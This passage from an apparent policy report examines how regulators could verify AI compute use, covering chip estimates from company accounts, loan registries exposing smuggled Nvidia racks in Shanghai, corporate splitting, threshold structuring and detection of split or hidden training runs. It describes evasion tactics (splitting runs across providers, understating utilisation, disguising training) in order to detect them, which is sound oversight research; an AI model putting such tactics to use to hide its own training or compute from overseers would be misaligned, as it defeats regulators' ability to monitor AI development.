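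Land and power records are better at showing where a project is than what it contains. A deed gives the buyer's legal name, which may be that of an unfamiliar subsidiary, such as xAI's MZX Tech. Power contracts are more informative because a utility cannot prepare for a load it doesn't know about. To supply Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, the utility Entergy had to ask the state's regulator to approve three new gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.3 GW.

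A private developer does not publish its accounts, but its investors, lenders and tax authority see them. A domestic regulator could demand the same documents. Outsiders depend on leaks and on the accounts of listed companies that do business with the developer.

### From Meta's accounts to a number of chips

Meta is a good example of what an outsider can learn from company accounts, because it relies mainly on Nvidia's chips. Its capital spending in 2025 was $72 billion, and an analyst can use Nvidia's revenue to estimate how much of that went to Nvidia. Nvidia's data-centre revenue that year was about $200 billion, and Epoch estimates that about 13% of it, or $26 billion, came from Meta. That would be 36% of Meta's capital spending.

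The next step is to estimate the price per H100e. Google reportedly ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. If a GB200 counts as 2.5 H100e, like the closely related B200, the price is $15,000 per H100e. Older chips cost more for the same computing power. Hsu agreed to pay about $23,000 for each H100 or H200. Meta bought both generations, so $20,000 per H100e is a reasonable middle value.

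H100e bought = capital spending × share spent on Nvidia ÷ price per H100e

The middle values imply that Meta bought about 1.3 million H100e (72 billion × 0.36 ÷ 20,000). Estimates range from about 960,000, using an 11% share of Nvidia's revenue and the higher price, to about 1.9 million, using a 14% share and the lower price. The true number is probably in the lower half of that range, because Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes networking equipment as well as chips.

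In January 2024 Meta said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) that year, which offers a partial check on the share. Epoch puts total Hopper sales in 2024 at about 2.7 million, so Meta would have bought 12.5% of them if it carried out the plan, which it never confirmed. Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue is 21% according to financial analysts' estimates and 18% according to a rough calculation from its capital spending. The difference is worth about $6 billion, or 300,000 H100e at the middle price.

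The range for Meta spans about 900,000 H100e, which is wide compared with anything a regulator might be looking for. A 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days needs only about a thirtieth as many H100s. An investigator can therefore use company accounts to show that a developer is operating on a very large scale, but needs records of particular machines to show that it has kept one cluster off a declaration.

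### Racks pledged as collateral in Shanghai

Lenders create records of the equipment they finance because they want a claim on specific property. In May 2024, Mint's *How Wall Street lenders are betting big on the AI boom* described a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave, backed by the company's chips, and at least two similar deals. A lender who accepts chips as security wants to know that they exist and that the borrower has not already pledged them to someone else. Recording the claim in a registry warns other lenders.

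In November 2026 Bloomberg reporters used loan filings of this kind to find export-controlled chips in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shanghai Shuoyao had borrowed 96 million yuan, about $13.5 million, from Shanghai Innovation Bank against collateral that included a server rack with a serial number. The reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that the manufacturer was Taiwan's Gigabyte Technology and that the model name matched a GB300 NVL72. Each of these racks holds 72 Blackwell Ultra chips, which have never been legal to ship to China without a US licence.

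One rack contains perhaps 180 H100e, far too little to matter on its own. At the price Google reportedly paid for GB200s, its 72 chips would cost about $2.7 million, a fifth of the loan, so the borrower probably pledged other equipment too, unless it paid a very high price for the rack.

A second company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips when it borrowed from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Its documents gave no serial numbers for the H200 servers, which made them harder to trace. According to customs data, in May 2025 Kezhan received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia described as "storage chassis", the frames that hold storage equipment. The product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 per unit was much too high for a frame but normal for a server with Hopper chips. At that price, the shipment contained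 about 42 units.

Both companies had equipment at the same Shanghai data centre, which has ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed. Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed itself sent chips there, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The reporters also could not establish how the rack reached China, because Gigabyte would not say who had bought it.

Reuters found more equipment in a Chinese central-bank registry that same month. Business Standard's *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 million in AI servers in China* gives the total as up to 764 servers and modules. Up to 512 of these were in leasing deals that the cloud company Century Litong made in 2024, with a declared value of $200 million, or about $390,000 per server. If each server held eight chips, as one of the deals specified, the total would be up to 4,096 chips, an estimate that requires no assumption about prices.

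The type of chip is less certain. The deal that specified eight chips per server covered 1,024 chips and listed their computing power as "989 PFLOPs". That is what 1,000 H100s would deliver at Nvidia's rated 16-bit speed, but the H800, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023, has the same rating. The Reuters report says the records do not establish that the servers contained prohibited chips.

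A separate inventory for the Shanghai site included more than 10,000 of Nvidia's ConnectX-7 networking cards. Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server uses ten, so 10,000 could equip about 1,000 servers, roughly twice as many as in Century Litong's leases. Spare cards and storage machines could account for part of the difference, but an inspector who had only the leases might still have missed half the site's servers.

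These cases show why financial records can reveal what a company hides elsewhere. An importer of restricted chips wants to hide them from the American authorities, but it has to describe them to borrow against them. The lenders, some with government ties, apparently saw no reason to refuse. The records cover only financed equipment, so a buyer with enough cash can stay out of them, and one server may appear in several filings if its owner refinances it. China could also close its registries to foreigners now that reporters have used them.

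### A data centre that its user does not own

Most special-purpose vehicles have an ordinary purpose, though they can look like concealment to someone who sees only the company names. Meta's Hyperion is a well-documented example. In October 2025 Meta announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. The funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture is to develop the site for about $27 billion, much of it borrowed from bond investors, and Meta will rent the whole site once it is built.

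The leases initially last four years, and Meta can extend them. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years, it may have to make a capped payment to cover a fall in the site's value. Investors in the venture therefore take some of the risk that demand for AI is lower than expected, and Meta avoids putting the full cost of the buildings on its balance sheet.

Under US accounting standards, a company must consolidate such a venture (include it in its own accounts) if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the venture's results and also has a potentially significant share of the losses or gains. This applies even if the company owns half or less of the venture. Regulators tightened these rules after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had used separate entities to hide debts from its investors. Meta does not consolidate the Hyperion venture. One could dispute that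 treatment because Meta will be the site's only tenant, and outsiders are able to do so because Meta published the main terms.

A developer would be concealing something if it left a guarantee out of its accounts, or told a regulator that it had no connection with a building it secretly controlled. The vehicle could have the same legal form whether or not the developer was hiding anything, so a regulator should treat its existence as unremarkable and ask for the lease, the guarantees and the names of everyone who can use the computers.

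The effect on estimates depends on what the vehicle owns. Hyperion's $27 billion is for buildings and for long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, so Meta's spending on chips should still appear in its own accounts. An estimate of chips based on those accounts would be unaffected, but an estimate of data-centre construction would be too low. At SpaceXAI, outside investors own some of the chips themselves, so an estimate based on the developer's capital spending would miss them. A threshold on total research spending works better for both arrangements than one on capital spending, because rent for chips or buildings is still a cost of research. But rent is paid in instalments, so a developer that rents may cross the threshold later than one that buys.

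### Split companies and paper buyers

The simplest way to evade a company-size test is to split into several companies. A developer that spends $1.6 billion on research could split into two that spend $800 million each, both below Ball and Ramakrishnan's threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to deal with this. A court can "pierce the veil" of a company that is a front and hold its owners responsible. Labour law can treat businesses with shared management and operations as one employer, and banking law groups companies under common control. Only a handful of firms could plausibly be at the frontier, so a sudden split would be hard to miss.

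That seems right for a well-known American company, but courts are slow and usually act after the event. An aggregation rule written into the law is quicker. California, New York and Illinois all add a developer's revenue to that of its affiliates. The published California and New York texts define an affiliate as anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, including through intermediaries. If a developer split into two companies with the same owner, their revenues would be counted together.

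The rule is weaker where nobody has control. Three investors who each own a third of a laboratory may all claim not to control it. New York's law goes further, because the bill text from the New York State Senate defines a "person" to include a group acting in concert. The state could therefore argue that companies with a common plan are one developer, even if they have no common owner.

Outsourcing raises a similar problem. A large company could pay a small, independent firm to train a model and then license it. The small firm's revenue would be below $500 million, and the large company could say it had trained nothing. The laws do cover anyone who "initiated the training", which might include the customer, but no court has yet decided. It is also unclear, as a reader's comment on *More on SB 53* points out, whether a company becomes a frontier developer by modifying someone else's frontier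 model, since the law counts the original training run together with later modifications.

A developer can also try to reduce the revenue figure. Moving invoices from December to January achieves little, because accounting rules spread a subscription over the months it covers. Reporting net instead of gross revenue could lower the figure more. If customers pay $700 million for a model through a cloud company that keeps 30%, the developer could report only the $490 million it receives. Neither California's nor New York's definitions specify how to measure "gross revenues" in such a case. Either state could settle the question by counting what customers paid.

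Spending tests can also understate a developer's compute, because a parent company or investor can provide chips free or at a discount. SB 1047 addressed this by valuing computation at average market prices, whatever the developer had paid.

Buyers that exist mainly on paper are harder to deal with, and smugglers use them too. The remedy is to record each company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. New York will require a privately held large developer to list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years. The list will show who is behind a developer that registers, but not one that stays hidden. Federal disclosure rules weakened in March 2025, when the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners to it.

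Kezhan's ownership shows the limits of corporate registries. Chinese records attributed 16.7% of the company to a subsidiary of the gaming company 7Road, Megaspeed's original parent, and 83.3% to NeXPower Japan. The Japanese registry contained one company called NeXPower, formed in March 2025. The claim that Alice Huang controls it came from the Chinese business publication Caixin. When Bloomberg's reporters visited the registered address, staff would not confirm that it was NeXPower's office. A few searches were enough to find the legal owners, but establishing control would probably have required someone with the power to demand bank records.

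No list of aggregation rules can anticipate every arrangement, so some laws add a general anti-avoidance clause. American companies, for example, must notify the antitrust authorities before large mergers. If they structure a deal to avoid notification, the merger rules disregard that structure and apply the duty to the substance of the deal. A similar clause for AI could cover unforeseen ways of dividing companies or delaying contracts. Its weakness is that the authorities must show that avoidance was the purpose, and a lawyer can nearly always suggest another one. Hyperion's structure would reduce a capital-spending figure, for instance, but Meta had good financial reasons for it. The clause would work best alongside specific rules, as a deterrent to arrangements with no other plausible explanation.

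### Monitoring chip purchases as banks monitor payments

Governments already rely on banks to look for suspicious payments. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest extending this to AI. Banks would report large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and watch payments to known chip makers, and governments would compare the reports with customs data. The proposal is modelled on the American system of suspicious activity reports. In the early 2010s, one bank's report under that system led investigators to an international bribery scheme, and more than $100 million was seized. Wasil and colleagues name shell corporations as the likely means of evasion.

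A more ambitious version would combine payments with public information about company ownership, building permits, electricity, water and hiring, and look for connections between them. Each record is weak evidence on its own. A new company with an unknown owner is unremarkable, and so is a shipment of storage frames, but a new company next to a very large data centre importing storage frames at $264,108 each is worth investigating. A computer could have flagged the mismatch between that shipment's description, product code and price on the day it arrived.

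Chips suit this approach better than most goods because they are expensive and few companies make them. Nvidia's data-centre revenue was about $200 billion in 2025. If banks reported every purchase above $10 million, sales of that value would produce at most 20,000 reports a year, plus more for resales. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 100 days would cost $670 million and could hardly go unreported. The 290 H100s that could reach the strictest proposed treaty limit would cost under $7 million, so catching them would require a lower reporting threshold. A $1 million threshold would raise the maximum to 200,000 reports a year.

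The harder problem is telling illicit purchases from honest ones. Suppose 100 of 20,000 purchases are illicit, and a screening program flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would flag 90 illicit purchases and 995 honest ones, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. A well-staffed agency could check 1,085 cases a year, but it could not keep up if the program also flagged signs of secrecy. Lawful data-centre projects routinely buy land through unfamiliar subsidiaries and put buildings into separate companies, so the program would then flag much of the industry.

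Wasil and colleagues classify financial intelligence as a method that a government can use without the suspected state's consent, but the Shanghai loans suggest that this is only partly true. The Chinese lenders knew what they were financing, and no American rule could have made them report it to Washington. Monitoring is more promising earlier in the chain, because smugglers often first buy their chips in countries without restrictions, through banks that may cooperate. A state that used its own chips and a secret budget could avoid those banks.

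Even so, financial records, unlike satellites and site visits, remain useful to an investigator long after the chips have moved. Century Litong's leases were about two years old when Reuters reported them. American banks must generally keep their records for five years, so an informant's tip could lead an inspector to a purchase that nobody questioned at the time.

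## The case that a published threshold invites evasion

If banks had to report every chip purchase above $10 million, a buyer who had read the rule could avoid a report by splitting a $12 million purchase into two of $6 million. Sceptics think every threshold in AI policy has this problem, whether it applies to operations, chips or dollars, and that it gets worse each year as computing gets cheaper.

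### What the sceptics object to

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposed $1 billion spending test, made the argument in late 2024 in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He was discussing proposals to make data centres identify customers who train large models. Checking every customer would be a huge burden, so officials would apply the check only above some amount of computing. Ball wrote that they would then be giving anyone who wanted to avoid the check "precise instructions for how to do so". A customer could divide a training run among several data centres and stay below the threshold at each.

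Ball did not expect OpenAI or its main rivals to do this. He accepted thresholds as a temporary way to get the biggest developers talking to the government. But he objected to lasting laws that impose costs on developers, because he feared they would push AI development out of sight, much as the war on drugs did with drug use.

He also argues that the technique would improve even if no government set a threshold. Large developers want to train across several sites because a single place may not have enough electricity, and universities would like to pool the few hundred chips each owns. Thresholds are therefore less to blame for splitting, but the regulator's job is also harder, because an honest developer and an evader could organise their work in the same way.

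Ball also described a dilemma in setting the threshold. A fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, so the government has to raise it to spare small ones. But small models keep catching up with older large ones. Ball's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and which he says had 1.8 trillion parameters. Eighteen months later, models with 8 billion parameters matched it on key benchmarks.

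Suppose better algorithms keep halving the computation needed for a given ability every nine months, and the price of computation keeps halving every two years. An ability that takes 10^26 FLOP and $125 million today would then take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP and $780,000 in four years. A developer could acquire it without reaching California's threshold or the EU's notification threshold, and without splitting or hiding any of the computation.

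*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models this problem. People in the model compare what an AI capability is worth to them with what it costs to acquire. As the cost falls, more of them want it, and a government trying to keep it from most of them has more people to watch. Export controls and rules on cloud access buy time by raising the cost. Sytsma would use that time to control whatever else a person needs to cause harm with the capability, such as laboratory materials for a biological weapon. He would also favour enforcement whose cost grows slowly as the number of people to watch rises. By that standard, an automated check of cloud accounts should stay practical for longer than a programme of site visits.

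Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make a broader objection in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank. They argue that applying the "count-and-cap" methods of arms control to AI is a "category error", because a missile has one purpose, while the same AI model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change visible to an inspector. They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would hold the United States to its terms. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access without seeking its agreement. According to a note in the paper, Claude 4.7, an Anthropic model, wrote most of the section containing the category-error argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

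Dodge and Hochberg are right that a chip count cannot reveal what a model does, but limiting training does not require knowing that. They say that chip-hours do not lend themselves to ceilings, but the number of chips sets one, since 10,000 chips can supply at most 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. The export controls they prefer also rely on published thresholds for chip performance, and by their own account governments enforce those controls badly. Their historical argument is harder to answer. After the First World War, other countries knew that Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did little about it, so better measurement would not have helped.

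### The $10,000 cash report

American banks have worked with a published threshold for more than 50 years. They must report to the Treasury any customer who deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A customer with $27,000 could try to avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of three days. Federal law therefore makes it an offence to split transactions in order to avoid the report, even if the money was earned honestly. A shop that deposits $9,000 a day because that is what it takes in commits no offence.

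GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, describes two ways that banks deal with split transactions. Under an aggregation rule that the Treasury added in 1987, a bank must add together transactions that it knows are for the same person, so three $4,000 deposits at different branches on the same day require a report. A bank must also file a suspicious activity report if it suspects a customer of splitting deposits over several days, even if no daily total exceeds the $10,000 threshold. To find such customers, banks look for repeated amounts just below the threshold and for accounts that share an address, an owner or a phone number.

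A rule on AI training would need a much longer window than one day, because a run can last for months and a developer can pause it. The EU comes close to this by counting all the computation that goes into a model over its life. American banks can also rely on their customers' names, because the law already requires banks to check them.

Linking transactions produces many false alarms. Anthony (2026), testifying to a House committee for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that banks had reported customers as suspicious because a transaction was below $10,000. Banks also filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten years to 2023, and law enforcement agencies opened only about 5.4% of them through the Treasury's main search system. Some agencies told GAO that large combined reports on unrelated people were of no use to them, and some businesses that file reports found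 the aggregation rule unclear.

Inflation caused part of this overload. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in 1972 and has never changed it. Adjusted for inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and making that adjustment each year would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year since 2014. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in the US Congress, would raise the threshold to $30,000 and then adjust it for inflation. The $10,000 threshold still applied in July 2026, when lawmakers from both parties pressed a senior Treasury official to raise it (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*).

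Indexing to inflation would mostly fix the threshold for cash reports, but a training threshold has no equivalent index. Larger training runs are a reason to raise it and better algorithms are a reason to lower it, so someone has to decide whether setting it too high is worse than setting it too low.

### Clustering below a threshold

A regulator can often tell that developers are responding to a threshold before it can tell which ones. Without a threshold, the number of training runs should fall gradually as size increases. If some developers limit the size of their runs, or understate it, too many runs will appear just below the threshold and too few just above.

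Suppose a regulator has size figures for a few hundred runs. It estimates how many runs to expect at each size, using data from the years before the rule or from runs far above and below the threshold. The figures in this table are invented.

| Size as a share of the threshold | Expected runs | Reported runs |
|---|---|---|
| 80–90% | 22 | 21 |
| 90–100% | 20 | 35 |
| 100–110% | 18 | 6 |
| 110–120% | 16 | 15 |

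Chance alone makes such counts vary by roughly the square root of the expected number, or about 4.5 for an expected 20. A count of 35 exceeds the expected number by 15, more than three times that variation, and a count at least that high would occur by chance only about 0.15% of the time. The band just above the threshold is also short by 12 runs, which nearly matches the 15 extra runs below it. If developers had only started more projects that year, the upper band would not have fallen short.

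The result does not show which runs were understated. About 20 of the 35 would have been just below the threshold anyway, so an inspector who picked one at random would probably pick an ordinary run. A developer may also have trained a smaller model to avoid the duties, which is lawful and perhaps what the legislature wanted. To find understatement, the inspector would have to compare each declaration with billing records or electricity use. The EU's permitted error makes this check more important. If a developer recorded a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP as 9 × 10^24, the error would be within the 30% margin but would put the run below the threshold. One such error could be honest, but if errors near the threshold nearly always favoured the developers, some would probably be deliberate.

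Hardware can also cause innocent bunching just below a threshold. Chips usually come in servers of eight, and companies like to order round numbers, so a regulator that set a threshold at 1,025 chips would find many clusters of 1,024 on the first day. Comparing the figures with those from before the rule would show that the bunching was already there.

This kind of test needs plenty of data. If a regulator expected three runs in a band, it would still find six or more by chance about 8% of the time. Only about 20 known models appeared to exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, so the test suits chip purchases and cloud jobs better than the largest models. It would also miss a run that a developer split into ten equal parts, because each part would be far below the threshold, among thousands of ordinary jobs. To detect the run, the regulator would have to find out that the ten parts belonged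 together.

### Adding up the parts of a run

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose a way for cloud companies to detect customers who evade a compute threshold. They consider customers who split a training run into consecutive jobs, split it into simultaneous jobs at several companies, or disguise training as something else.

The cloud company first sorts each job using measurements it can take without seeing the customer's code or data. It looks at how many operations the chips could perform during the job, how fast they could perform them, and how fast the servers exchange data. The company classifies a job as training if it exceeds the limits on all three measures, and as possible training if it exceeds only one or two. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the operations limit at 10^24,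 because a job well below the legal threshold may be part of something larger.

The company then adds together a customer's possible training jobs. Consecutive jobs count as one, and so do simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If a customer ran 50 jobs of 2.5 × 10^24 operations one after another, each would be far below 10^26, but their total of 1.25 × 10^26 would trigger an inspection. Disguising the jobs does not help much, because adding misleading activity does not remove the operations that training needs.

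The method also sets a limit on speed, which matters more than the addition. Seferis and Fist aim to slow evasion rather than make it impossible. They assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, and count the method as a success if an undetected run would take three years or more, by which time the field will have moved on. A run of 10^26 operations spread over three years needs about 1.06 × 10^18 operations per second, the rated speed of roughly 1,100 H100s. Anyone who rented more than that, for any purpose, would be on the inspection list. That would always include OpenAI, and also a large company that only uses somebody else's model to answer customers' questions.

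The method therefore tests how much a customer rents more than what the customer is doing. That seems defensible, because a big customer is hard to overlook and the inspection can establish what it is doing. Seferis and Fist accept the false alarms, arguing that few companies can afford to train a leading model. But 1,100 H100s is a modest number by now, and the list of flagged customers would grow every year.

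They argue for the method but do not test it on real cloud records, so "feasible" in their title describes an untested design. They also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest runs, that each knows who its customers are, and that they share what they know with one another or with a regulator. The last assumption matters most if a customer splits a run across several companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which Fist also co-wrote, acknowledges that providers would find it hard to combine their data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) adds that the defence fails if customers can disguise training well enough to fool each provider.

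Cloud companies already measure each customer's use in order to bill for it, as Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*. Identity checks aimed at AI are further behind. The Biden and Trump administrations both proposed them, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, which was still urging the government to act in 2026. It cites Shenzhen University's use of restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud, which came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) judged that work on identity checks and monitoring was moving too slowly to deal with split runs.

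*Governing Through the Cloud* also notes that each new generation of leading models has needed about ten times more training computation than the last. A developer that split its training to stay below a fixed threshold at every provider would therefore need about ten times as many providers each time to keep up. If every provider reported customers above 10^24 operations, a 10^26 run would take at least 100 providers, and Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten could host one. This argument applies to a developer trying to reach the frontier. Ball and Sytsma argue that someone who only wants an ability the leaders had four years ago needs less computation each year, and such a developer would have less and less to split.

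### Chips designed to fit the export rules

The best-documented response to a published threshold in AI was a chip redesign, not hidden training. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that reached two limits at once: a total processing performance (speed times bit length) of 4,800, and a rate of 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 scored about 5,000 and reached exactly 600. Nvidia then made the A800, an A100 with slower links, which was legal to sell because it fell below the second limit. It later made a version of the H100 with slower links for the same reason.

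| Chip | What Nvidia reduced | What it kept | US rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Links, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | The A100's arithmetic speed | October 2023 |
| H800 | Links, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | The H100's speed on AI arithmetic | October 2023 |
| H20 | Arithmetic speed, by about 85% | Faster memory than the H100 | April 2025 |

The government was slow to respond. Former officials told Allen that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but it did not issue new thresholds until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the 12 months to the end of that October, though that figure covers all its products. The H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the government blocked it, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train models that surprised American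 policymakers in early 2025.

The 2023 rule dropped the condition about links, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence. For slower chips it introduced a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ area of the processor die in square millimetres

Without this measure, a manufacturer could have sold small, efficient dies that each scored below 4,800, and the buyer could have used them in large numbers. The rule covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of 1.6 or more, and chips that scored at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 or more.

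Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, about 1% below the first of these limits. Its die measured about 814 square millimetres, so its density was 2.9, below the second limit too. On a die half that size, the same speed would have doubled the density to 5.8, and the rule would have covered the chip. Nvidia therefore had to use a large, expensive die and leave most of its computing capacity switched off.

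Epoch AI estimates that China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, or about 220,000 H100e, by the time of the 2025 restriction. ChinaTalk puts the number of chips at about 1.5 million. That implies a price of roughly $12,000 per chip but $82,000 per H100e, more than three times what Hsu agreed to pay for H100s and H200s. Chinese buyers probably wouldn't have paid that much for arithmetic alone. The H20 also has fast memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers questions. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably more powerful than an H100 for that work, despite its much slower arithmetic.

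So the 2023 thresholds did limit arithmetic, which is what they measured. If China had gained the same number of H100s instead of H20s, it would have had almost seven times as much added arithmetic for training. The thresholds did not restrict the use of finished models in the same way because they set no limit on memory. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs* reported that in April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20, citing its memory and the links between chips. The government reversed itself in July, but the Chinese authorities then told companies not to buy the chip, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over*.

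All of this was avoidance, because Nvidia openly designed its chips around published rules and the government knew what it was selling. An inspector would have found no violation, and the only remedy was to change the rule. The A800 and H800 show how little a company may have to give up when a rule measures the wrong thing. The H20 is more encouraging for regulators, because Nvidia had to give up most of the chip's arithmetic speed to stay below the 2023 limits.

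### Replies for small and scattered sites

Scher and colleagues' treaty proposal, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would require owners to register any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) examines whether a developer could instead train a leading model across many small sites. According to the modelling behind the paper, this is feasible at extra cost. The treaty would already forbid it, but inspectors who found one small site might struggle to prove that it was part of a larger operation.

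MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a limit on memory. Owners would have to register a cluster if it exceeded either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory, 1,280 gigabytes. A cluster of chips like the H20, which have a lot of memory for their speed, would reach the memory limit first. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret operation and require five times as many sites. The estimate comes from a simulation that extends published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the exact factors are uncertain.

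More sites would mean more people who could talk, and MIRI wants the treaty to reward and protect researchers who report violations. If each technician had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting the operation, it would stay secret 37% of the time with 1,000 technicians and less than 1% of the time with 5,000. These figures assume that each technician understands the work and decides independently. A state that punished informers could make all of them less willing to report at once. If the chance fell to 1 in 10,000, an operation with 5,000 technicians would stay secret about 61% of the time.

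MIRI would also have the parties locate most existing chips when the treaty begins, so that few remain for a secret network, and would allow the United States and China to demand inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors would try to connect each site with others, perhaps through traffic records, though an evader can obscure those. Rahman also recommends forensic accounting. Purchases seem promising to examine because somebody has to pay for the chips at every site.

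A limit as low as 16 H100s, only two standard servers, risks covering too much. The world's stock at the end of 2025 would have filled about 1.3 million clusters of that size. In the worst case, the register would have that many entries and be as neglected as the Treasury's cash reports. The real number would be much smaller because most chips are in far larger clusters, but the limit would still cover many universities and ordinary businesses. That is easier to justify under a treaty that halts dangerous AI development than under a law that requires safety reports from developers.

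For a domestic regulator, aggregation rules are probably the more useful response. A rule that adds together the compute of related companies and accounts removes most of the benefit of splitting a training run, provided the regulator can find out which ones are related. The rule also has to count enough of the work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could game a count that leaves out repeated computations and abandoned branches of a training run. The paper also recommends counting the teacher models used in distillation, which the EU's guidelines now exclude.

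Regulators could also make the threshold matter less. If all the duties begin at 10^26 operations, a developer has a strong reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^25. That reason would be much weaker if the duties grew in steps, or if inspectors picked some runs at random from below the threshold. American tax authorities publish the tax rates but keep secret the formula that helps them choose which returns to audit. An AI regulator could publish the threshold for legal duties and keep secret the levels at which it starts to look for linked accounts. The same approach would improve Ball's $1 billion spending test, which is also a published number.

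These methods can deter evasion without catching everyone. If evasion would gain a developer $100 million when it succeeds and cost it $900 million when it fails, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection exceeds 10%. A government can impose a loss of that size on a company within its borders by fining it or barring its models from sale. When a state breaks a treaty, the loss depends on what the other parties are willing to do. If they would do nothing, as with the Treaty of Versailles, even certain detection would not deter the state.

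## Whether a declared data centre can hide a training run

A hidden training run should be easiest to catch at a data centre the developer has declared, because inspectors know where the building is and can count the chips and read the electricity meter. But a large site usually does several kinds of work at once, so a developer could hide an undeclared run among the declared jobs.

One view is that computing totals are enough to rule out a hidden training run, but Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from MIRI, argues that totals reveal little about what a site actually ran. The case for totals is that if inspectors know how much computing a site did in a month, and the declared jobs add up to nearly that amount, little is left for a hidden run. Totals are also easy to collect, since cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour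 (one chip running for one hour), and sharing them discloses almost nothing about a developer's models or customers.

Cankaya envisages a demanding agreement that would let developers run only approved models and would ban some uses of them, such as covert influence campaigns. Measuring total computation doesn't help enforce rules like these, because a banned use need not take more computation than a permitted one. A total is more relevant to a limit on training computation, because it measures the right quantity, but whether it is accurate enough depends on how its error compares with the limit.

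### The unexplained part of the total

The check rests on an identity:

chips × speed × utilisation × time = declared work + unexplained work

A site with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation performs about 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. A 10% error in that total is about 10^25 FLOP, which is the EU threshold for a single model. A developer that achieved 40% utilisation but reported 36% would leave that much computation unreported. At a larger site, a smaller percentage error is enough. Colossus 2, with about 1.1 million H100e, would perform over 10^27 FLOP in a month, so a 1% error could hide a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

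Inspectors can establish the number of chips and the hours they run almost exactly, and a chip's rated speed is on its data sheet. Utilisation is the least certain term in the calculation. According to Erben and colleagues, it typically falls between 20% and 60% when developers train language models. The example site would perform 5 × 10^25 FLOP a month at 20% utilisation and 1.6 × 10^26 at 60%.

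Baker and colleagues describe a version of the check that assumes a utilisation instead of measuring it. Inspectors assume the developer ran its declared jobs about as efficiently as anyone could, calculate how many chip-hours those jobs needed, and subtract that from the chip-hours the site used. The example site used 72 million. If inspectors assume 50% utilisation and an honest developer reached only 40%, its declared work accounts for 57.6 million chip-hours, and the other 14.4 million look like a hidden run. If they assume 40% and the developer secretly reaches 50%, it can do 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP of undeclared work and still account for every chip-hour.

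Inspectors could reduce the false alarms by helping honest developers reach the assumed efficiency. Even so, Baker and colleagues think checks made from outside the chip work best for agreements that can tolerate a small undeclared share. At the largest sites, a small share is enough for a training run above the EU threshold, so Cankaya seems right about those sites even if the only rule is a limit on training computation.

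### Accurate declarations and complete ones

Baker and colleagues treat the accuracy and completeness of a declaration as separate problems. A declaration is accurate if the jobs it lists happened as described, and complete if it leaves out no large job. A developer that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and reported half of that has made an inaccurate declaration. If it reported that model correctly but left out a second one, the declaration is accurate but incomplete. Completeness also requires having no undeclared buildings, which inspectors have to look for separately.

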